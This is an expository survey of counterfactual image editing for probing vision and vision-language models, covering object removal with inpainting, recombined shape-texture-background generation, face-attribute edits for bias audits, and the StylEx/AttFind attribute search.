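The inpainter in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk* comes from an editor that the same three researchers, Shetty, Fritz and Schiele, described in *Adversarial Scene Editing* (2018). They first tried a single generator that redrew the whole picture, and trained it to lower an object classifier's score. When they used it to remove a person, it lowered the score by adding adversarial noise and shifted the colours of the entire image. An editor trained against a classifier can therefore fool the classifier without making the intended edit.

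They solved this by dividing the work between two networks. A mask generator chooses the pixels to cut out, and an inpainter fills the hole. If x is the photograph, m is 1 inside the hole and 0 elsewhere, and G is the inpainter, the edited picture is

y = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ G((1 − m) ⊙ x).

Only the mask generator learns to lower the object's score, and it cannot add content to the picture. The inpainter fills the areas that are cut out, and it is trained only to make realistic fills and to accurately reconstruct patches cut out at random. Without a restriction on its masks, the mask generator cut out 37.7% of the picture on average, and the editor removed the wrong objects in 36% of cases. Adding a discriminator that compared the masks with real object outlines reduced these figures to 20.2% and 16%.

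Exact outlines made poor masks. When Shetty and colleagues cut objects out along hand-drawn outlines, a separate classifier still detected the object in 34% of cases. Inpainting left a silhouette of the object. In a test on 100 pictures, three judges agreed that the person was gone in only 30% of cases when the masks came from a standard segmentation network, and in 73% after the researchers widened those masks by a few pixels.

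A classifier is an imperfect check on whether an object has been removed, since it may infer the object from its surroundings. Shetty and colleagues had to avoid this in training too, because an object classifier that kept learning from the edited pictures began to predict the missing object from context. Human checks are less prone to this problem, but they are expensive.

### Objects that nobody touched

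*Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk* tests a model's use of context by erasing one object from an image and examining the model's output for another. It uses slightly widened versions of outlines drawn by people, and leaves out objects that cover more than 30% of the image because the inpainter would have to generate too much of the scene.

The first test concerns a classifier that scores a photograph for each of 80 kinds of object. Take a picture of a desk with a computer mouse, a keyboard and a monitor. The researchers remove each object in turn, which gives three edited pictures, and compare their scores for "mouse". The two pictures that still contain the mouse should score at least as high as the one without it. In general, if S_i is the score for object i and I − c_j is the picture without object j, the classifier fails when

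min S_i(I − c_j) < S_i(I − c_i), where the minimum runs over all removable objects j other than i.

The classifier failed this test in 34% of cases, averaged over the classes. One picture scored 4.67 for "keyboard" with the keyboard removed, but only 1.99 with the keyboard present and the monitors removed. High accuracy did not prevent such failures. On ordinary photographs the mouse classifier had an average precision of 0.88, where 1 is perfect, yet it failed the test more than 90% of the time. There were few failures for zebras, elephants and giraffes, which look distinctive.

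This measure is strict because one bad edit is enough for a failure, and a crowded picture has more objects to remove. When the average score of the edited pictures was used instead of the minimum, the failure rate was 24%, which is probably fairer. Traces of a badly erased mouse could still inflate both failure rates.

In the second test, the researchers remove an object from a picture, run the segmentation model UperNet again and check how well it labels the rest. They count a class as affected if its IoU with the correct labels changes by more than a set threshold. Removing cars affected the road class in 21% of pictures and the sidewalk class in 22%. In some examples the model labelled part of the road as sidewalk once the car was gone, which would be dangerous in a self-driving car.

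Some effects of removing an object are not faults in the model. Removing a plant changed the labelling of its pot in 50% of cases, which is understandable because an empty pot looks like a rubbish bin. The count also includes cases where the labelling improved. For example, the model labelled chairs and sofas better after the researchers removed an armchair that it could confuse with them.

To check whether traces of editing caused the changes, the researchers mirrored the mask and inpainted the region it then covered, leaving the car in place. In the examples they show, the segmentation stayed virtually the same. This is good evidence that the model doesn't react to inpainted patches in general, but weaker evidence about the patch where the car stood, because an inpainter could fill that space with something that resembles pavement.

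UperNet also segmented roads and sidewalks less accurately in unedited photographs without cars. Its IoU was 0.86 for roads and 0.67 for sidewalks in 258 street photographs with cars, compared with 0.68 and 0.40 in 149 without. Streets without cars may differ in other ways, so this comparison alone would not show that the cars matter, but it makes it less likely that inpainting artefacts explain the results on edited photographs.

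### Training on the edited photographs

The same edits can reduce the dependence they reveal. The researchers tried two methods for the classifier. One removes a random object and its label from training pictures, and the other adds a penalty whenever the scores are in the wrong order. They also tested the classifiers on UnRel, a collection of real photographs of objects in unusual settings.

| Training | Precision on ordinary photographs | Failures (minimum) | Failures (average) | Precision on UnRel |
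|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 0.60 | 34% | 24% | 0.50 |
| Random removal | 0.61 | 32% | 22% | 0.54 |
| Penalty for wrong order | 0.60 | 25% | 14% | 0.52 |

The penalty reduced failures most, as expected, because it trains the classifier on the quantity that the test measures. Random removal barely changed the failure rate but did better on the unusual photographs. When the training set contained only pictures with several objects, the order reversed, with 0.51 for the penalty and 0.49 for random removal. A lower failure rate on edited pictures therefore doesn't reliably predict which classifier will perform better on real ones.

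Training the segmentation model on edited pictures cut the share of affected roads from 21% to 9% and of affected sidewalks from 22% to 14%. The IoU for sidewalks rose from 0.40 to 0.46 in real streets without cars, but fell slightly, from 0.67 to 0.65, in streets with cars.

Filling the holes realistically made little difference to training. Averaged over all classes, the IoU was 0.379 with inpainted holes and 0.375 with empty ones. Leaving the object in the picture but ignoring its label gave 0.354. Object size had a larger effect. Removing objects at random, including beds and sofas too large to inpaint well, lowered the IoU from the original model's 0.377 to 0.320.

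### Generating shape, texture and background separately

Object removal cannot show how a classifier would respond to an ostrich with the texture of a strawberry or an ostrich underwater. Sauer and Geiger (2021) built a generator for such combinations in *Counterfactual Generative Networks*. It produces new images rather than editing existing photographs.

The generator contains three copies of BigGAN, a GAN that draws objects from the 1,000 ImageNet classes. One copy supplies the object's shape as a mask m, another its texture f, and the third a background b. A fixed formula combines them:

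x = m ⊙ f + (1 − m) ⊙ b.

During training, all three copies receive the same class label and the same random numbers, and the combined picture must match what the original BigGAN draws from them. Each copy also has a task of its own:

- For shape, a separate network outlines the most prominent object. Training pushes the values of the mask towards 0 or 1 and penalises masks that are nearly empty or nearly full.
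- For texture, the program takes 36 small patches from the object and arranges them in a grid. The texture copy learns to produce a picture that resembles the grid, so fur or feathers gradually cover the whole frame.
- For background, training reduces the outlining network's response until the object shrinks and disappears.

After training, each copy can receive a different label, which gives 1,000³, or a billion, combinations of classes. One example is a triumphal arch with the texture of an Indian elephant in front of a viaduct.

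An ordinary generator learns the correlations in its training data, so if every 0 in a set of handwritten digits is red, it has no examples from which to learn a green 0. Sauer and Geiger tested whether separate generation solves this problem, using digits whose foreground and background textures matched their class in training but were random in the test. A classifier trained on these digits got 10.1% right, no better than guessing. Adding pictures from an ordinary GAN gave 10.4%, while adding recombined pictures gave 85.7%, so the gain came from the new combinations rather than from having more pictures.

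For ImageNet, they trained a ResNet-50 classifier with three outputs, one each for shape, texture and background. They measured its preference for shape on pictures that combine the outline of one object with the texture of another. The original classifier followed the outline 21.4% of the time, the new shape output 54.8% and the texture output 16.7%. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76.1% to 74.0%. A classifier trained only on ImageNet pictures restyled as paintings followed the outline 81.4% of the time, but its accuracy fell much further, to 60.2%.

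The 54.8% preference for shape comes from the shape output alone, while the accuracy, with its seemingly small drop of 2.1 points, comes from the average of all three outputs. Sauer and Geiger do not show that a single output has both the stronger preference for shape and the high accuracy.

### Swapping the background

Sauer and Geiger used an existing test with nine broad classes to measure how much a model relies on the background. The test places each object on a background from another picture, either of the same class or of a random class. The background gap is the difference in accuracy between these two cases.

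| Training | Original pictures | Background of same class | Random background | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 95.6% | 86.2% | 78.9% | 7.3 points |
| ImageNet and recombined pictures | 94.2% | 83.4% | 80.1% | 3.3 points |
| Only pictures with random backgrounds | 73.3% | 71.5% | 71.3% | 0.2 points |

The same-class background plays the same role as a reconstruction in GAN editing. Both composites contain a cut-out object, so the effect of cutting and pasting largely cancels. Comparing the random background with the original picture would have given a difference of 16.7 points for the first classifier, more than twice the gap between the two composites.

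Recombined pictures narrowed the gap by 4 points, but only 1.2 came from better accuracy on random backgrounds, and the other 2.8 came from worse accuracy on backgrounds of the same class. A small gap is desirable only if accuracy stays high. In the last row, an extreme case, the classifier hardly depends on the background but is much less accurate.

Separating the parts also makes the pictures less realistic. Sauer and Geiger measured this with the Inception score, which is higher when the pictures are varied and a classifier recognises a clear object in each. Their generator scored 130.2 and BigGAN scored 202.9. This comparison uses pictures whose three parts have the same label, since the score is not meaningful for unnatural combinations. Visible faults include sky in the texture for a small bird and a dog's snout left in the background. The method also assumes one main object per picture,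 so it does not suit street scenes.

### Which edit suits which question

Removing the car is the natural way to test whether a model needs a car to recognise a road. The edited image still looks like an ordinary photograph, and most of its pixels are real. Removal is less useful for cues that cover the whole object or most of the picture, such as texture or background. Recombination can separate those cues even if they always occur together in the training data, but the resulting pictures look stranger, so a fall in the score may partly reflect their unfamiliarity. Replacing the background of a real photograph, as Canizales and colleagues did with pictures of ships, is a compromise between the two methods.

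Some recent datasets use both kinds of edit in sequence. *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025) erases an object with an inpainter called LaMa, then uses a second network to fill the gap with a different object, whose relatedness to the scene is low, medium or high. Another version contains a newly painted object of the original kind, which is a good baseline because it was edited in the same way. *Common Inpainted Objects In-N-Out of Context* (2025) provides 73,929 pictures with labels that state whether the painted object fits its surroundings. Three vision-language models assessed the object's location, its size and whether it belonged with the objects around it, and the dataset gives a label only where all three agreed. The labels may therefore contain the same mistakes that a similar model would make when tested on these pictures.

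### Tests of vision-language models

Vision-language models take in pictures and text and answer in words. They can describe a scene freely, so there may be no class score to compare. Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026), in *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description*, compared descriptions instead. They collected five descriptions of each original photograph from a model and five of the same photograph with one object erased. A language network turned each description into a vector. The importance of the object is

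1 − (average cosine similarity between the two sets of descriptions).

Researchers used the image editor Nano Banana 2 to make 1,306 edited versions of 307 scenes, and people checked the edits. The team tested 19 models and collected descriptions from 227 people, each of whom was meant to see only one version of any scene. The models picked the object that mattered most to people in 57% to 65% of scenes. Two groups of people agreed with each other in 73% of scenes, so the models were closer to human agreement than a comparison with 100% would suggest.

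Size accounted for part of the difference. In one scene, removing a fishing rod changed people's descriptions from fishing equipment to a pile of rubbish, but all 19 models ranked something else first. A white bird in the same scene covered a much larger area than the rod. Models that gave more weight to size tended to agree less with people. The models were also less sensitive than people to the removal of a person.

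Wen and colleagues compared their measure with three kinds of heatmap on one small open model. Objects that ranked high on their measure tended to rank low on the heatmaps, with average correlations between −0.24 and −0.34. This is further evidence that heatmaps cannot replace editing the image, at least for models that generate text.

If a model's description changes little after an object is removed, the model may not have used the object, or it may have inferred that the object was still there. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *MissingBench-Verified*, tested the second possibility by erasing an essential part of an object, such as an aeroplane's horizontal stabiliser, from 118 photographs. They asked ten models whether the part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible. The models correctly reported the part as visible in 93.2% to 98.3% of the original photographs,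 but correctly answered "not visible" for only 44.1% to 75.4% of the edited ones.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest score, 44.1%, but it called the missing part clearly visible in only 16.1% of cases and usually chose "hard to see" when it was wrong. Qwen 3.5 Flash scored slightly higher, at 47.5%, but called the part clearly visible in 51.7% of cases. Most models did better when given a simulated detector's report that the part was absent, though all but a few results stayed below 75%. More reasoning did not improve GPT-5.2's answers. In one case, a model cropped the picture correctly and the crop showed no stabiliser, but the model attributed its absence to the cropping.

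Guo and colleagues present this as a demonstration that the problem exists, not as a ranking. With 118 pictures, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 9 points. The high scores on the original pictures are also weak evidence of careful image analysis, because a model that always answered "visible" would score 100% on those pictures.

Erasing objects can also help screen photographs before another experiment. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) removes one object from each photograph and checks whether the model still detects it from context. If it does, the original photograph is a poor test of whether the model locates objects by sight. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) erases objects to build data for weakening unwanted associations, much as the 2018 work did for roads and cars.

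Inpainters have improved since 2018, but researchers still choose objects carefully. The unlearning dataset accepts only objects that cover 1.5% to 20% of the picture, barely overlap with others and lie away from the border. *How Do Inpainting Artifacts Propagate to Language?* (2026) studies one reason for this caution, the effect of faults in diffusion-based fills on captions. The filters probably make the fills more believable, but they exclude the large and overlapping objects that a model might depend on most.

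## Changing one attribute of a face

Unlike a car, age, skin colour and make-up have no outline to cut along, so an inpainter cannot erase them. Testing whether a classifier responds to them takes a generator that can redraw the face. Faces were the first subject on which researchers widely used concept edits to look for bias. If changing an attribute that a classifier should ignore consistently shifts its output, that is evidence of bias. Faces also make leakage easy to see, since almost anyone will notice if a man gains a beard along with longer hair.

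### A smile classifier that responds to lipstick

Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Bias with Generative Counterfactual Face Attribute Augmentation*, tested a classifier that decides whether a person is smiling. They trained it on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels for 40 attributes, and it was right 89.3% of the time. They also trained a Progressive GAN on CelebA, which generates faces from latent vectors of 128 numbers. They found a direction d of length 1 for each attribute, much as Yang and colleagues did for scenes, but they started from labelled photographs. For lipstick, they used an encoder to get latent vectors for 800 faces with lipstick and 800 without, then used 80% of these vectors to fit the boundary between the two groups.

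Smiling is correlated with several other attributes in CelebA, so a direction for lipstick could easily include a smile. To guard against this, the team made smiling equally common in both groups. They also balanced the label "male" to weaken the correlations among attributes associated with it.

If f is the classifier's probability of a smile, the average shift in score is

S(d) = E[f(G(z + d)) − f(G(z))].

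Both pictures come from the generator, so reconstruction error does not affect the comparison. The team also counted the decisions that flipped at a threshold of 0.5, separately for each direction because opposite flips can cancel in an average.

| Attribute added | "Smiling" faces that became "not smiling" | "Not smiling" faces that became "smiling" |
|---|---|---|
| Lipstick | 1.7% | 16.3% |
| Heavy make-up | 1.6% | 12.4% |
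| No beard | 0.8% | 11.8% |
| Goatee | 12.4% | 0.9% |
| Stubble | 11.8% | 2.2% |
| Youth | 7.0% | 2.6% |

The classifier's errors on ordinary photographs fit most of this pattern. It wrongly detected a smile on 17.5% of unsmiling faces with lipstick and 12.1% of those without. It missed 13.0% of smiles on faces with a goatee and 6.7% of smiles on faces without one. These differences could have other causes, but they make it less likely that faults in the generated pictures alone caused the flips.

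It is less certain that the attribute in each row caused the flips. Moving towards heavy make-up sometimes also removed a beard or changed the length of the hair. Lipstick, make-up and a missing beard have similar flip rates, which would be expected if their directions changed many of the same features. The table also does not reliably rank the attributes, because a step of length 1 may not add as much visible lipstick as goatee.

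The direction for high cheekbones also changed the mouth, so Denton and colleagues concluded that it revealed nothing about bias. They judged by eye that the directions for youth, blond hair, stubble and make-up left the expression unchanged, but a smile classifier may respond to a change in the mouth too small for them to notice. They named checks by human raters as a next step.

### Grids of faces, rated by people

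Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues built their method around such checks in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020). They studied classifiers that label a face male or female. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had tested three commercial classifiers on photographs of members of parliament from six countries in Scandinavia and Africa, and reported that all three made many more errors on dark-skinned women than on other groups. Balakrishnan's team wanted to know whether skin colour itself caused the errors.

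They worked as follows:

1. Generate 5,000 faces with StyleGAN2. Have people rate each one for gender, skin colour, age, hair length, facial hair, make-up and smiling, and for how fake it looks.
2. Use the ratings to fit a direction for each attribute. A classifier could supply the labels more cheaply, but its own biases would then pass into the directions.
3. Use projection to make each direction run parallel to the boundaries of all the other attributes, so that a step along it brings a face no closer to them and no farther away. Before this adjustment, shortening the hair also made faces look more masculine.
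4. Move a random starting point to where the boundaries for skin colour, hair length and gender meet. From there, step to each combination of light or dark skin, short or medium hair, and male or female. This gives a grid of eight matched faces, which the team call a transect.
5. Repeat this for 1,000 starting points, and have people rate all 8,000 new faces too.

Five people rated each of eight attributes in each of 13,000 pictures. Collecting these 520,000 judgements online took about ten hours.

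The team replaced the generator's target values with the second round of ratings. In one grid, the generator was set to produce a woman but the raters saw a man, so the team counted the face as male. Failed edits therefore become correctly labelled pictures instead of false classifier errors. The team removed faces that looked fake, fell between two categories, or belonged to children or teenagers, which left 5,335 pictures.

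### Skin colour or hair length

The team trained two classifiers, one on CelebA and one on FairFace, a dataset designed to be more balanced. On the parliament photographs, both made the most errors on dark-skinned women, as the commercial systems had. On the grids, skin colour had no consistent effect on errors among faces of the same gender and hair length, but the classifiers made more errors on women with short hair than on women with longer hair.

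Some attributes still changed together in the grids, so the team also fitted a logistic regression:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β₁₇x₁₇

Here p is the probability that the classifier makes an error, and each x is 1 if the face belongs to a certain group, such as "short hair", and 0 otherwise. A β of 0.7 roughly doubles the odds of an error, which would raise an error rate of 10% to about 18%. Facial hair, gender, make-up, hair length and age had significant effects, while the effect of skin colour was negligible.

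Balakrishnan and colleagues attribute the disagreement to hair. Almost none of the light-skinned women in the parliament photographs had short hair. Suppose a classifier misclassifies 20% of women with short hair and 5% of other women, whatever their skin colour. If 80% of the dark-skinned women and 10% of the light-skinned women have short hair, the error rate will be 17% for dark-skinned women and 6.5% for light-skinned women.

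Both studies could therefore be right. The photographs show how often a classifier fails for a given group of people, whether or not hair length causes the failures. The grids are a better guide to fixing the classifier. The parliament results suggest adding dark-skinned women to the training data, whereas the grids suggest adding short-haired women and long-haired men of all races.

The finding that skin colour has no effect is less secure than the finding about hair. When the generator turned a dark-skinned man into a dark-skinned woman, it tended to add earrings. Nobody had rated earrings, so the regression could not adjust for them. If they helped the classifiers recognise dark-skinned women, they could have hidden an effect of skin colour. Similarly, the generator often added a beard when it lengthened a man's hair, which probably explains why long hair did not lead to more errors on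 men. The team also did not test the commercial systems on the grids, so the result does not rule out skin-colour bias in those systems.

### Adding a causal graph

Saloni Dash, Vineeth Balasubramanian and Amit Sharma, in *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers*, propose an editor that follows a causal graph, a diagram of which attributes affect which others. An encoder E computes a latent vector from a photograph x and its attribute labels a. The experimenter changes one label, and the program updates any labels that depend on it, which gives a new list a_c. The generator then draws

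x_c = G(E(x, a), a_c).

The baseline is the reconstruction, G(E(x, a), a), which uses the same latent vector with the original labels. The researchers define bias as the share of pictures whose label the edit changes from 0 to 1, minus the share whose label it changes from 1 to 0.

One experiment tested a classifier trained on CelebA's "attractive" label, using 10,000 photographs and leaving out any that already had the attribute to be added. Values above 0.05 or below −0.05 counted as significant.

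| Change | Labels that flipped | Bias towards "attractive" |
|---|---|---|
| Black hair | 10.3% | 0.018 |
| Black hair and pale skin | 18.0% | 0.158 |
| Blond hair | 11.5% | −0.020 |
| Blond hair and pale skin | 15.5% | 0.073 |
| Brown hair | 9.9% | 0.041 |
| Brown hair and pale skin | 18.6% | 0.164 |
| Fringe | 10.6% | 0.005 |
| Whole picture brighter | 19.2% | −0.001 |

The table has no row for pale skin alone, but its contribution can be seen by comparing the rows for each hair colour with and without it. Adding pale skin to a change of hair colour raised the bias by 0.14 for black hair, 0.09 for blond and 0.12 for brown. Dash and colleagues write that most flips for blond hair with pale skin went towards "not attractive", which contradicts their table. Pale skin also ranked highest among the attributes that pushed the classifier towards "attractive". They state that wearing a necklace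 produced no bias, but give no figure.

Making skin paler also brightens part of the picture, so the brightness test is a useful control. Brightening the whole picture flipped more labels than making skin paler did, but about equally in both directions. General brightness therefore does not explain the consistent shift towards "attractive".

The same row shows a weakness in the measure. The researchers argue that a classifier with zero bias satisfies counterfactual fairness, which requires that changing a sensitive attribute leave each individual's prediction unchanged. But for brightness, their measure was almost zero even though 19.2% of the labels flipped. The measure detects whether an edit favours one answer overall, so a low value does not mean that individuals get the same answer before and after the edit. The flip rate should appear beside it, as it does in their table.

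Training the classifier to give similar scores to a reconstruction and its edited version also reduced the bias. For black hair with pale skin, the bias fell from 0.159 to 0.032, while accuracy fell only from 82.6% to 82.3%. The pictures for training and for measuring bias came from the same editing model, so it is unclear whether the bias would also be lower on pictures from another source.

Human checks played a smaller part than in the study of hair and skin colour. People tried to pick the edited face in each of ten pairs, and across 66 responses they got 5.15 right on average, about what guessing would give. The edited faces therefore looked as realistic as the reconstructions. But this test does not rule out leakage, because a person can fail to spot an edit that changed make-up or age along with skin colour.

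### Holding the rest fixed or letting effects follow

The finding about pale skin did not need the causal graph. In the graph for that experiment, each attribute affects only the picture, so changing skin colour leaves all the other labels unchanged. An edit changes other attributes only in a separate experiment on age, where the graph has arrows from youth to grey hair, a receding hairline and eyeglasses. Making faces older gave a bias of −0.136, and making them younger gave 0.087.

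These figures combine the classifier's response to an older face with its response to grey hair, a higher hairline and glasses, and the paper does not report the effects separately. An experimenter could hold those three attributes fixed and make only the rest of the face look older. If the bias were then −0.05, the other −0.086 would come from the three attributes or from their interaction with the older face.

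As with a felled tree and its shadow, an edit that changes a person's age can also change the effects of age, such as grey hair, or hold them fixed. Here the choice affects what counts as discrimination. Suppose a company screens job applicants with a classifier that gives lower scores for grey hair but not for wrinkles. An edit that holds hair colour fixed would reveal no age bias, although the classifier would put older applicants at a disadvantage. An audit of how the classifier treats older people should therefore let hair colour change with age. The engineer who has to repair the classifier also needs the edit that holds hair colour fixed, to find out that the problem is hair colour.

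Allowing an edit to change an attribute's effects does not mean accepting every change the generator makes. Make-up and long hair may occur together in photographs, but putting on make-up does not lengthen anyone's hair. Denton and colleagues warn that their latent space captures only which attributes tend to occur together, not what causes them.

*Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces* shows how easily the two can blur. It also tests an attractiveness classifier, and it calculates two scores for each attribute:

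- Necessity is the probability that a face labelled "attractive" would lose the label if the attribute changed.
- Sufficiency is the probability that a face labelled "not attractive" would gain the label if the attribute changed.

These are similar to the flip rates for the smile classifier. On 200 generated faces, adding make-up or making the face younger was most likely to make the classifier add the label, and adding baldness or a moustache was most likely to make it remove the label. But other attributes often changed along with the chosen one. The paper presents this as a sign of realism at one point and as a drawback in its conclusion. It seems more like a drawback, because the method assumes that the attributes are independent and has no causal graph to justify the extra changes.

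A drawback of using a graph is that someone must decide where the arrows go. Few people would dispute an arrow from age to grey hair. But Dash and colleagues chose not to draw one for gender, because they saw no way to avoid building in social conventions. They criticise an earlier graph in which gender affects smiling and narrow eyes.

### Whether gender and race can be edited in isolation

Some critics reject such edits on principle. Denton and colleagues cite Issa Kohler-Hausmann, who argued in a 2019 law review article against treating race as something that could be changed while everything else about a person stays the same. On this view, anyone who asks "what if this person had been of another race?" misunderstands what race is in a society. With pictures, it is hard to decide which visible features belong to the group and which merely accompany it. An editor that turns a man's face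 into a woman's might change the jaw, hair, eyebrows and make-up, and nothing in the picture determines which of these count as gender.

One reply is to edit only visible features. A beard is associated with men but does not make someone a man, so a test can add a beard without claiming to change anyone's gender. Denton's team left out CelebA's label "male" for this reason. The label is binary, and the celebrities show a narrow range of gender expression, so an edit based on it would mostly reproduce stereotypes. The team recommends that other researchers avoid such edits. Editing only visible features makes the test well defined, but the test can then show only that a feature such as lipstick changes the output, not how the classifier treats women as a group.

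Balakrishnan and colleagues instead define gender as what a casual observer would report on seeing the picture. A generated face has no gender identity, but people perceive a gender in it, and the raters mostly agreed. For most attributes, the typical spread among the five ratings was about a tenth of the scale. With this definition, researchers can check whether an edit worked, but they still have to decide which features to hold fixed. Balakrishnan and colleagues estimate the effect of gender using a regression that holds beards and make-up constant. If the regression left out beards and make-up, some of their effect would be counted as an effect of gender. They acknowledge this problem in the case of earrings, which may or may not be part of gender depending on the culture.

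The audits are still useful, but the objection limits how their results can be stated. "The effect of gender" depends on which features changed and which stayed the same. When an audit reports only a change from "male" to "female", readers have to guess what the classifier responded to. Publishing a list of the changed and unchanged features, along with ratings of what people saw in the pictures, lets others test the claim.

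### Audits of newer models

*Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) extends the method to systems that decide whether two pictures show the same person. Testing these systems requires several pictures of each person, but generated faces don't show real people, so human raters had to judge whether two faces looked like the same person. They also rated the faces' attributes. The dataset has 48,000 pairs made from 10,200 faces, with 555,000 human judgements. The researchers used it to test three public models.

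*Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) examines how CLIP matches faces with captions that use traits from two theories of how people judge one another. The faces come from CausalFace, a set of GAN images in which race, gender and age vary independently of one another and of pose, expression and lighting. The effects of changing pose, expression and lighting provide a scale for comparison. If changing the race of a face affects CLIP's matching more than changing the lighting does, the effect is hard to dismiss as ordinary sensitivity to small changes.

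Some audits have returned to real photographs. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) changes the apparent race and gender of a face with edits meant to leave the clothing and background unchanged. Across 480 pairs of pictures, the average difference was 0.141 inside the face region and 0.022 outside it. The edits are concentrated on the face, but the changes outside it may still matter. If these are averages per pixel and the face fills a tenth of the picture, the total change is larger outside the face than inside it (0.9 × 0.022 = 0.0198 against 0.1 × 0.141 = 0.0141). The measure also cannot detect unintended changes within the face, such as a new expression or a younger look.

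As a further check, the researchers had GPT-4o label a subset of the faces. Its labels matched the intended race in 97.9% of cases and the intended gender in all of them, so the edits were easy to recognise, at least for another vision-language model. Exaggerated stereotypes would also be easy to recognise, so the check would be more informative if people also rated how typical each face looked and whether its age or expression had changed.

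## StylEx: a GAN trained to explain one classifier

Most of the tests so far start with a concept that someone has already named, such as trees, lipstick or skin colour, but a classifier may also depend on something that nobody thought to test. Oran Lang and colleagues at Google developed StylEx, described in *Explaining in Style*, to find such attributes. They train a StyleGAN2 generator together with one classifier, then search for the generator's style values that change the classifier's score most. People name the attributes only at the end, by looking at the edited pictures. The results are searched counterfactuals, but each edit aims to change only one attribute.

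### Training the generator with the classifier

Nothing in ordinary GAN training rewards a generator for drawing the details that a particular classifier depends on, such as the signs of disease in a retina. Lang and colleagues therefore include the classifier C in the training. The classifier itself stays fixed, while an encoder E, a generator G and a discriminator D learn together. For each training picture x, the program does the following:

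1. The classifier scores x, which gives C(x).
2. The encoder turns x into a latent vector E(x).
3. The program appends C(x) to this vector, and each layer of the generator computes its style values from the result.
4. The generator draws a reconstruction, x′ = G(E(x), C(x)).
5. The discriminator judges how real x′ looks, and the classifier scores it.

The encoder takes care of inversion, so the method works on photographs. Training minimises the sum of four losses:

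L = L_adv + L_reg + L_rec + L_cls

- L_adv is the usual contest with the discriminator.
- L_reg comes from StyleGAN2. It encourages latent steps of equal length to change the picture by about the same amount.
- L_rec is ‖x′ − x‖₁ + LPIPS(x, x′) + ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖₁. The first part compares colours pixel by pixel, and the second compares the look of the two pictures. The third is small if the encoder returns nearly the same latent vector for both.
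- L_cls measures how far the classifier's output on the reconstruction differs from its output on the original. With p for the original's probabilities and p′ for the reconstruction's, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence Σ p′ log(p′/p).

Suppose the classifier gives the original image 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog", and gives the reconstruction 0.6 and 0.4. Then L_cls is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31. If the outputs were identical, L_cls would be zero. Blurring a small detail may hardly affect the other losses but greatly increase L_cls if the classifier depends on that detail.

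L_cls therefore reduces the part of a measured effect that comes from reconstruction error. But the classifier can give two pictures the same score for different reasons, so a low L_cls does not prove that the reconstruction kept the features the classifier used.

Training StylEx takes a lot of computation, and every new classifier needs its own generator. The original training took about a week on eight graphics processors, according to van de Geijn, Kyriacou and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Explaining in Style*, who rebuilt the method with some help from Lang.

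### What the style values control

A generator's style values together form StyleSpace. In *StyleSpace Analysis*, Zongze Wu, Dani Lischinski and Eli Shechtman count 9,088 of these values in a StyleGAN2 that generates images 1,024 pixels wide. Of these, 6,048 act on the maps inside the network, and 3,040 act where the network converts maps into colours.

Wu and colleagues compared StyleSpace with the other latent spaces by generating 500,000 faces and scoring them with 40 attribute classifiers. They measured disentanglement, which is 1 if every entry of a vector captures at most one attribute. The score was 0.31 for the random vector z, 0.54 for w and 0.75 for the style values. They also found 1,871 channels that mainly affected one region of the picture. Different channels controlled whether an ear was visible, what shape it was and whether it had an earring. None of the 3,040 colour channels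 had a local effect.

Wu's team found the channels for a chosen attribute from as few as 10 to 30 example pictures. For each channel, they computed how far the examples' values were from the average across all generated pictures, then divided the mean of these differences by their spread. A high ratio means the examples consistently have an unusual value in that channel. The method requires someone to supply examples of the attribute, and it selects channels that correlate with the attribute without checking whether changing them affects a classifier.

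### The AttFind search

AttFind, the second half of StylEx, selects coordinates by their effect on the classifier. (A coordinate is one style value.) To find what makes a classifier answer "dog", it works like this:

1. Take a set of pictures that the classifier does not label "dog".
2. In each picture, move one style coordinate up by a fixed amount, redraw the picture and record the change in the score for "dog". Do the same for a move down, then repeat both for every other coordinate.
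3. Average the changes over the pictures. If a coordinate raises the average score in both directions, discard it as inconsistent.
4. Choose the coordinate and direction with the largest average rise.
5. Remove the pictures whose score this edit raised by more than a threshold t, since one attribute is enough to explain them.
6. Return to step 3 with the remaining pictures, and stop when none are left or the search has found the desired number of attributes.

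The scores are logits, the numbers a classifier computes before converting them to probabilities. A logit can still change noticeably when the probability is already close to 0 or 1.

Here is an invented example with four pictures of cats and a threshold of 1. The table gives the change in the logit for "dog".

| Coordinate and direction | Cat 1 | Cat 2 | Cat 3 | Cat 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
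| 12 up (ears droop) | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 87 up (ears widen) | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 40 down (pupils grow) | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 63 up (no clear change) | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 63 down (no clear change) | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

In this example, moving coordinates 12, 87 and 40 the other way lowers the score. Coordinate 63 has the highest average, but it raises the score in both directions, so AttFind discards it and chooses coordinate 12. That edit explains cats 1 and 2. For the other two cats, coordinate 87 averages 0.1 and coordinate 40 averages 1.4, so AttFind picks coordinate 40 next. Choosing the two consistent coordinates with the highest averages in the table would have given two ear attributes that work on the same two cats.

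With 250 photographs and 5,000 coordinates, step 2 of the search requires generating 2.5 million pictures, though later rounds can reuse the scores.

Lang and colleagues applied StylEx to classifiers with at least 95% accuracy. For cats and dogs, the top attributes included an open mouth, eye shape, and pointed or dropped ears. For perceived age, they included glasses, eyebrow thickness and white hair. For retinas and leaves, the top attributes matched known signs of disease.

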